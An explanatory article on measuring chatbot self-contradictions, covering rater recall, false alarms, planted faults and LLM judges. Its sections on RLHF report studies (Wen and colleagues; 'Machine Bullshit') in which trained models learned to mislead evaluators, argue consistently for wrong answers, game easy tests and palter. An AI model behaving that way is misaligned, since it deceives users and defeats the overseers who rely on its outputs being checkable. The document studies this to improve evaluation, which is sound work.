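The rater from the first section flagged turn 14 correctly and turn 18 by mistake. After locking those answers, the rater sees four pairs of turns. The rater then judges whether the third pair is a needless repetition and whether each of the others is a contradiction.

| Pair | What the turns advise | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | The lamb needs four hours in the oven; the potatoes go in halfway through its two hours | Contradiction |
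| 4 and 26 | Bake the tart on Friday so that it can set overnight; bake it on Saturday because it goes soggy overnight | Contradiction |
| 8 and 20 | Take the cheese out of the fridge an hour before serving; take the cheese out an hour before serving | Needless repetition |
| 4 and 8 | The tart needs a night in the fridge; take the cheese out of the fridge an hour before serving | No fault (false suggestion) |

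A careful rater accepts the first three and rejects the last. Recall for the conversation rises from one third to 100%. Precision rises from one half to only three quarters because the mistaken flag on turn 18 remains. The rater may want to withdraw that flag because turn 18 isn't on the list. Here that would be correct, but a rater who drops every flag that the machine doesn't confirm will also lose real contradictions that only a person noticed. The evaluator should record withdrawals and ask for a reason.

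The rater should be able to open the full conversation from each pair, since a turn in between might explain the change. If the user had asked in turn 23 for a tart that didn't need a night in the fridge, turn 26 would be a sensible reply. For the same reason, somebody has to check the false suggestions against the whole conversation. Turns 12 and 26 would make a poor false suggestion, because the lamb is in the oven for four hours on the day of the dinner, and advising the user to bake a tart that afternoon might be a real mistake.

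Suppose the rater also gave the conversation 4 out of 5 at first and 2 after seeing the pairs. The second rating reflects more faults, but the first may be closer to the impression of the user, who had no list and thanked the chatbot at the end.

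## Comparing chatbots when faults go unseen

Even when raters miss some faults, their ratings can show which of two chatbots makes fewer mistakes, as long as they find the same share of each chatbot's faults. The evaluator then needs many more conversations than if raters caught every fault. If raters find a smaller share of one chatbot's faults, that chatbot can get the better result even if it makes more mistakes.

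### From the true rate to the observed rate

Raters flag a turn either because they noticed a real fault or because they raised a false alarm. If *π* is the prevalence of faults, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of sound turns that raters flag, the observed share of flagged turns is

*q* = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

The overlap between ABC-Eval raters suggests a recall of 0.44 for self-contradictions, if none of their flags were false alarms. Suppose raters have that recall and also flag 2% of sound turns.

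| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a fault | 5% | 10% |
| Flags on real faults | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| False alarms | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Observed rate | 4.1% | 6.2% |

Chatbot B makes twice as many mistakes but looks only one and a half times as bad. The difference between the two observed rates is

*q*(B) − *q*(A) = (*r* − *f*) × [*π*(B) − *π*(A)]

so a true difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 2.1.

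Smaller differences take more data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of turns needed from each chatbot is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*q*(A)(1 − *q*(A)) + *q*(B)(1 − *q*(B))] / [*q*(B) − *q*(A)]²

Perfect raters would need about 430 turns from each chatbot, and these raters need about 1,730, four times as many. Misses alone would raise the requirement to about 1,030 turns, and false alarms account for the rest. At 15 chatbot turns per conversation, these raters need 116 conversations from each chatbot instead of 29. The real numbers are both higher, because turns from the same conversation aren't independent.

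False alarms become a bigger problem as chatbots improve. If the two chatbots have faults in 0.5% and 1% of turns, the same raters report faults in 2.2% and 2.4%, and nine out of ten flags on the better chatbot are false. Detecting the difference would take about 80,000 turns from each chatbot, compared with 4,700 for perfect raters. Raising recall to 100% would cut the 80,000 to about 17,000, while removing every false alarm would cut it to about 11,000. For a good chatbot, paying somebody to check the flags may therefore help more than finding raters who miss fewer faults.

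An evaluator who has estimated recall and the false-alarm rate, for example with planted faults, can work backwards to the true rate:

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This converts 4.1% and 6.2% back to 5% and 10%. It doesn't reduce the number of turns needed, because it magnifies random error and the difference equally.

### When raters miss more of one chatbot's faults

So far, recall has been the same for both chatbots. Now suppose, ignoring false alarms, that one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes subtle ones.

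| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a fault | 10% | 12% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Observed rate | 8% | 4.8% |

The worse chatbot looks much better, and more data will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. With 1,000 turns from each chatbot, a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.003 in favour of the wrong one. The ranking reverses whenever the ratio between the recalls is larger than the ratio between the fault rates. Here raters' recall is twice as high for the first chatbot's faults, so the second could have faults in almost 20% of its turns and still look better.

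Raters' recall can differ between two chatbots even if both write in the same style. If one mostly contradicts what it said a moment ago and the other mostly contradicts what it said 20 turns ago, raters will probably catch a larger share of the first chatbot's contradictions. A developer who fixes only contradictions of recent statements will see the observed rate fall by a larger percentage than the true rate.

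The remedy is to estimate recall separately for each chatbot, but this requires many planted faults. Suppose the evaluator plants 100 faults in each chatbot's conversations, and raters find 80 of the first chatbot's and 40 of the second's. The 95% intervals for recall are then 71–87% and 31–50%, which put the true fault rates at 9.2–11.3% and 9.6–15.5%, before allowing for any other sampling error. Because these ranges overlap, the evaluator has enough evidence to withdraw the wrong ranking but can't tell which chatbot has the lower fault rate.

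The planted faults also have to be as hard to notice as the faults each chatbot makes itself. If an evaluator plants the same obvious contradictions in both sets of conversations, recall will be about equal for both, and the correction will not change the ranking.

### Confident answers

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's tone affects how many of its errors people catch. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models, all now obsolete, summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Prolific workers then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response contained various kinds of error. The researchers asked the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and checked a subset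 of the responses themselves.

The table leaves out responses in which the model refused the request, which were common in the cautious style.

| Style | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: workers | Misrepresents the request: researchers | Repetition: workers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
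| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

The workers counted the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, where the researchers counted the most. Even if every error the workers counted was real, they found only about 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones.

It is less certain that the assertive answers were worse. The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from Hosking and colleagues' use of a majority vote to combine the workers' answers, which lowers recall when most workers miss an error. The researchers also wrote the hidden instructions, and they acknowledge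 that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

The study provides almost no evidence about self-contradiction, because the researchers found only one in each of the three styles. Its texts were also single answers, so raters didn't have to remember earlier turns. Tone could matter less for contradictions, because a rater can confirm them without outside knowledge, but it could matter more if a confident-sounding turn gives the rater no reason to scroll back.

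Another result suggests how tone might have this effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers rightly called these answers irrelevant. They were also more likely to call them factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a first impression, which then affects how they judge each kind of error. If so, a fluent, confident chatbot would make a good first impression, and workers would flag fewer errors of every kind. Workers' ratings of assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assured.

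### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers can also unintentionally train a chatbot to make mistakes that people overlook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people can't see a fault, the reward model doesn't learn to penalize it, so the chatbot doesn't learn to avoid it.

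Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could see the text but had far too little time to read it. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

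The question-answering model had two versions. One was trained with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbots, and the other with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
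|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more correct. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 53% to 30%. Wen and colleagues calculated these figures only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the drop. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes either way and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

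One change they describe concerns contradictions. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed that its argument was faulty. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, so a rater who counted contradictions would have recorded an improvement.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code for the trained models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they conclude that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to game. The model was given only the opening of each text during training, and the reward model was given none of it, so neither had much chance of learning which answers were right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the experiments, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. Wen and colleagues reply that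 withholding the text from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, and the bugs don't change the fact that the original evaluators approved many more wrong answers from the trained models. It is now unclear whether ordinary RLHF produces models like these, and how large the effect would be.

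*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). None of these is a contradiction, and a vague chatbot may even contradict itself less because it makes fewer definite claims.

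### Missed faults in preference data

A simple calculation shows what missed contradictions do to the choices that developers use for training. A rater compares two replies, one of which contradicts something from 20 turns earlier. If the rater notices the contradiction, which happens with probability *r*, they choose the other reply. If not, they choose the contradictory reply with probability *s*, depending on how well it reads. The consistent reply then wins with probability

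1 − *s*(1 − *r*)

| Recall | Consistent reply wins, if both read equally well (*s* = 0.5) | Consistent reply wins, if the contradictory one reads better (*s* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 86% |
| 0.44 | 72% | 61% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 44% |

When the replies read equally well, missed contradictions weaken the preference for the consistent reply but don't reverse it, and a developer can compensate by collecting more choices. In the bottom right cell, however, the data favour the contradictory reply, and a reward model trained on more of the same data will only learn that preference more precisely. With *s* at 0.7, the reversal happens when recall is below about 29%. If raters miss enough global contradictions, training could therefore reduce local contradictions while leaving global ones unchanged or even encouraging them.

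Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of on imitations of human judgment. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. A developer has no answer key for ordinary conversations, but could have someone check a sample of the pairs for contradictions, with the conflicting turns side by side, and correct the choices raters made because they missed a contradiction.

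### Whether LLM judges do better

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates conversations or lists their faults. It costs little and isn't affected by boredom, so it could label the extra turns needed when raters miss faults. But the formula for the observed rate applies to a judge as much as to a person, and cheap labels don't help if the judge's recall differs between chatbots.

In 2023, Finch and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was much worse than people at labeling contradictions in the doubly rated ABC-Eval conversations. For both kinds of contradiction, its F1 against the human labels was less than half the F1 between two human raters.

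| Label | F1 between raters | F1 of GPT-3.5 | Turns flagged by a rater | Turns flagged by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 0.44 | 0.21 | 101 | 250 |
| Partner contradiction | 0.49 | 0.19 | 151 | 79 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 129 | 148 |

These figures imply that only about 15% of its self-contradiction flags matched a human one, and that it flagged about 36% of the turns that a rater had flagged for self-contradiction, but only about 14% for partner contradiction. Finch and colleagues read its explanations and found that they often failed to account for earlier turns, and sometimes confused the order of events or who had said what. An evaluator who ranked chatbots by these labels would mostly have been counting false alarms. However, the labels cost only about $0.02 per conversation for each behaviour, compared with $0.29 to $1.96 for human labels.

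Judges have improved greatly since then. In MEDAL, Mendonça and colleagues compared twelve of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, with human annotators on 600 dialogues in six languages. The judges were about as good as people at recognising dialogues without a given fault, but people were reliably better than the best judge at detecting seven of the eight kinds of fault, mainly because the judges missed more. The gap was small for repetition and factual errors, and largest for lack of empathy and lack of common sense, where even the best judges had an F1 below 0.4.

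MEDAL has no separate label for contradictions and counts them as "incoherent", along with statements that don't follow from the context. GPT-4.1's judgments changed most on this label when Mendonça and colleagues ran the model repeatedly. They had picked many of the dialogues because GPT-4.1 had found a fault in them, so the collection probably contains too few of the faults that language models overlook, and the judges' true recall may be lower than it appears.

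In *SKG-Eval*, Shil and Samui (2026) studied contradictions across turns. Their method uses a language model to turn each message into short statements, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism", and stores them in a graph. It then checks each new statement against earlier ones about the same subject for negations, opposites and different numbers, ignoring changes that the user asked for. In the birthday conversation, it should be able to match "bake the tart on Friday" with "bake the tart on Saturday" however many turns separate them, if the model extracts both in a similar form.

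| Evaluator | Mean F1 on planted faults |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown one turn | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o, shown the whole history | 60.4 |
| Graph method | 79.8 |

The test used only six conversations, which Shil and Samui wrote to include the kinds of conflict their method looks for. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a current judge may do much better. The judge in the first row detected some contradictions without seeing the earlier turn, which shouldn't be possible. It may have recognised some of the planted faults as false or odd on their own, in which case the test doesn't measure only memory.

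When Shil and Samui asked a judge for overall scores instead, it gave six chatbots averages between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1. Scores this close together leave almost no room to distinguish a chatbot that contradicts itself from one that doesn't, so evaluators who use a judge should probably ask it for specific faults, as they would with human raters.

That creates a different risk, because a judge may overlook faults that nobody thought to describe. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) argue in *Towards Automated Error Discovery* that language models have trouble with errors their instructions don't mention. When they asked GPT-4o to name the type of error in a conversation's last turn, it was right in 25–49% of cases on ABC-Eval conversations, depending on the set of error types, and in at most 33% on those from SODA-EVAL. The task tested naming faults rather than finding them, and the SODA-EVAL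 labels themselves came from GPT-4. But the results suggest that when a chatbot fails in a new way, a judge with an old list of faults may miss the failure or misclassify it.

Unlike raters, judges can easily compare the latest reply with each earlier part of the conversation separately, as Finch and colleagues suggest. The distance between the two turns would then no longer matter, but a check limited to those turns would miss any request for a change that the user made in between.

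### Scoring a judge against incomplete labels

Most of these results measure judges against human labels, which miss faults themselves. Suppose 1,000 turns contain 100 contradictions, and the human labels include 44 of them and no false alarms. A perfect judge flags all 100. Its recall is 100%, but its precision appears to be only 44%, since 56 of its flags have no human label to match. Its F1 is

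2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 0.88 / 1.44 = 0.61

A judge that flags exactly the 44 contradictions people noticed and misses the other 56 scores a perfect 1.0 against their labels. Developers who tune a judge to match such labels will therefore train it to miss the kinds of contradictions that people miss.

This makes some published results hard to interpret. Mendonça and colleagues call the precision of all their judges middling and infer that judges exaggerate how common faults are. They may be right, but some of the apparent false alarms could be real faults that the annotators missed, as some of GPT-4's suggestions in *STORYSUMM* turned out to be. Correlations with human ratings have the same weakness. On long conversations from MultiChallenge, Shil and Samui report a correlation of 0.74 for their method and 0.61 for GPT-4o with the full history. If the raters missed contradictions, a better detector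 could have correlated less well with their ratings.

Automated judges and people may also miss the same faults. Developers train most judges partly on human preferences, so a judge may share people's weakness for confident prose. If both overlook contradictions in a fluent chatbot's turns, they will agree that it is the better one, and an evaluator could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Nobody seems to have measured how often they miss the same faults in long conversations.

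Planted contradictions would show how often people and the judge miss the same ones, as they do among raters. If people miss 56% and the judge misses 30%, and their misses are independent, both would miss about 17%. If both miss close to 30%, people add almost nothing to the judge's recall. For unplanted faults, an adjudicator can settle the turns on which people and the judge disagree, and the evaluator can score both against those decisions.

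### Faults that nobody notices

Human judgment is still needed, because finding faults is only part of evaluating a chatbot. Whether a conversation was engaging, kind or useful depends partly on how people felt about it. If most people find a reply cold, it makes little sense to say that they overlooked its warmth. Empathy was among the hardest qualities for the judges in MEDAL to assess. When annotators disagreed about a dialogue, several explained afterwards that they simply had different opinions. A judge that always gives the same verdict would hide such differences. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that evaluators should represent them instead of forcing a single correct answer.

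A fault that no user notices also arguably does little harm. The birthday chatbot repeats its advice about the cheese in turn 20, and a user who has forgotten turn 8 may even find the reminder helpful. A companion chatbot that names blue as its favourite colour and later names green has probably done no harm if the user doesn't remember. Counting these faults as heavily as ones that annoy people would misrepresent what the chatbot is like to use. On this view, low recall is partly desirable, because raters filter out faults that wouldn't have bothered users either.

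That argument fails when somebody acts on what the chatbot said. The user in the birthday conversation never notices the change of advice about the tart. If the first advice was right, the tart won't have set when the guests arrive, but a rating at the end of the chat comes too early to reflect this. The same contradiction in advice about medicines or a tax deadline could do serious harm, because a user who didn't notice it wouldn't know to ask which advice was correct. The study by Wen and colleagues shows how far approval can diverge from correctness when people have no time to check.

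Raters are also imperfect stand-ins for users. A user who has bought the ingredients for Friday has more reason than a paid rater to remember the day, so some contradictions that raters miss will still annoy users.

An evaluator can treat the two kinds of fault differently by also asking adjudicators whether a user who followed either turn in a confirmed contradiction would be worse off. The contradiction about the tart would count as harmful, unlike the one about the favourite colour. The evaluator can report the rate of harmful contradictions, corrected for recall, alongside people's ratings of conversation quality. People may well prefer the chatbot that misleads them more often, and a combined score would hide that preference.
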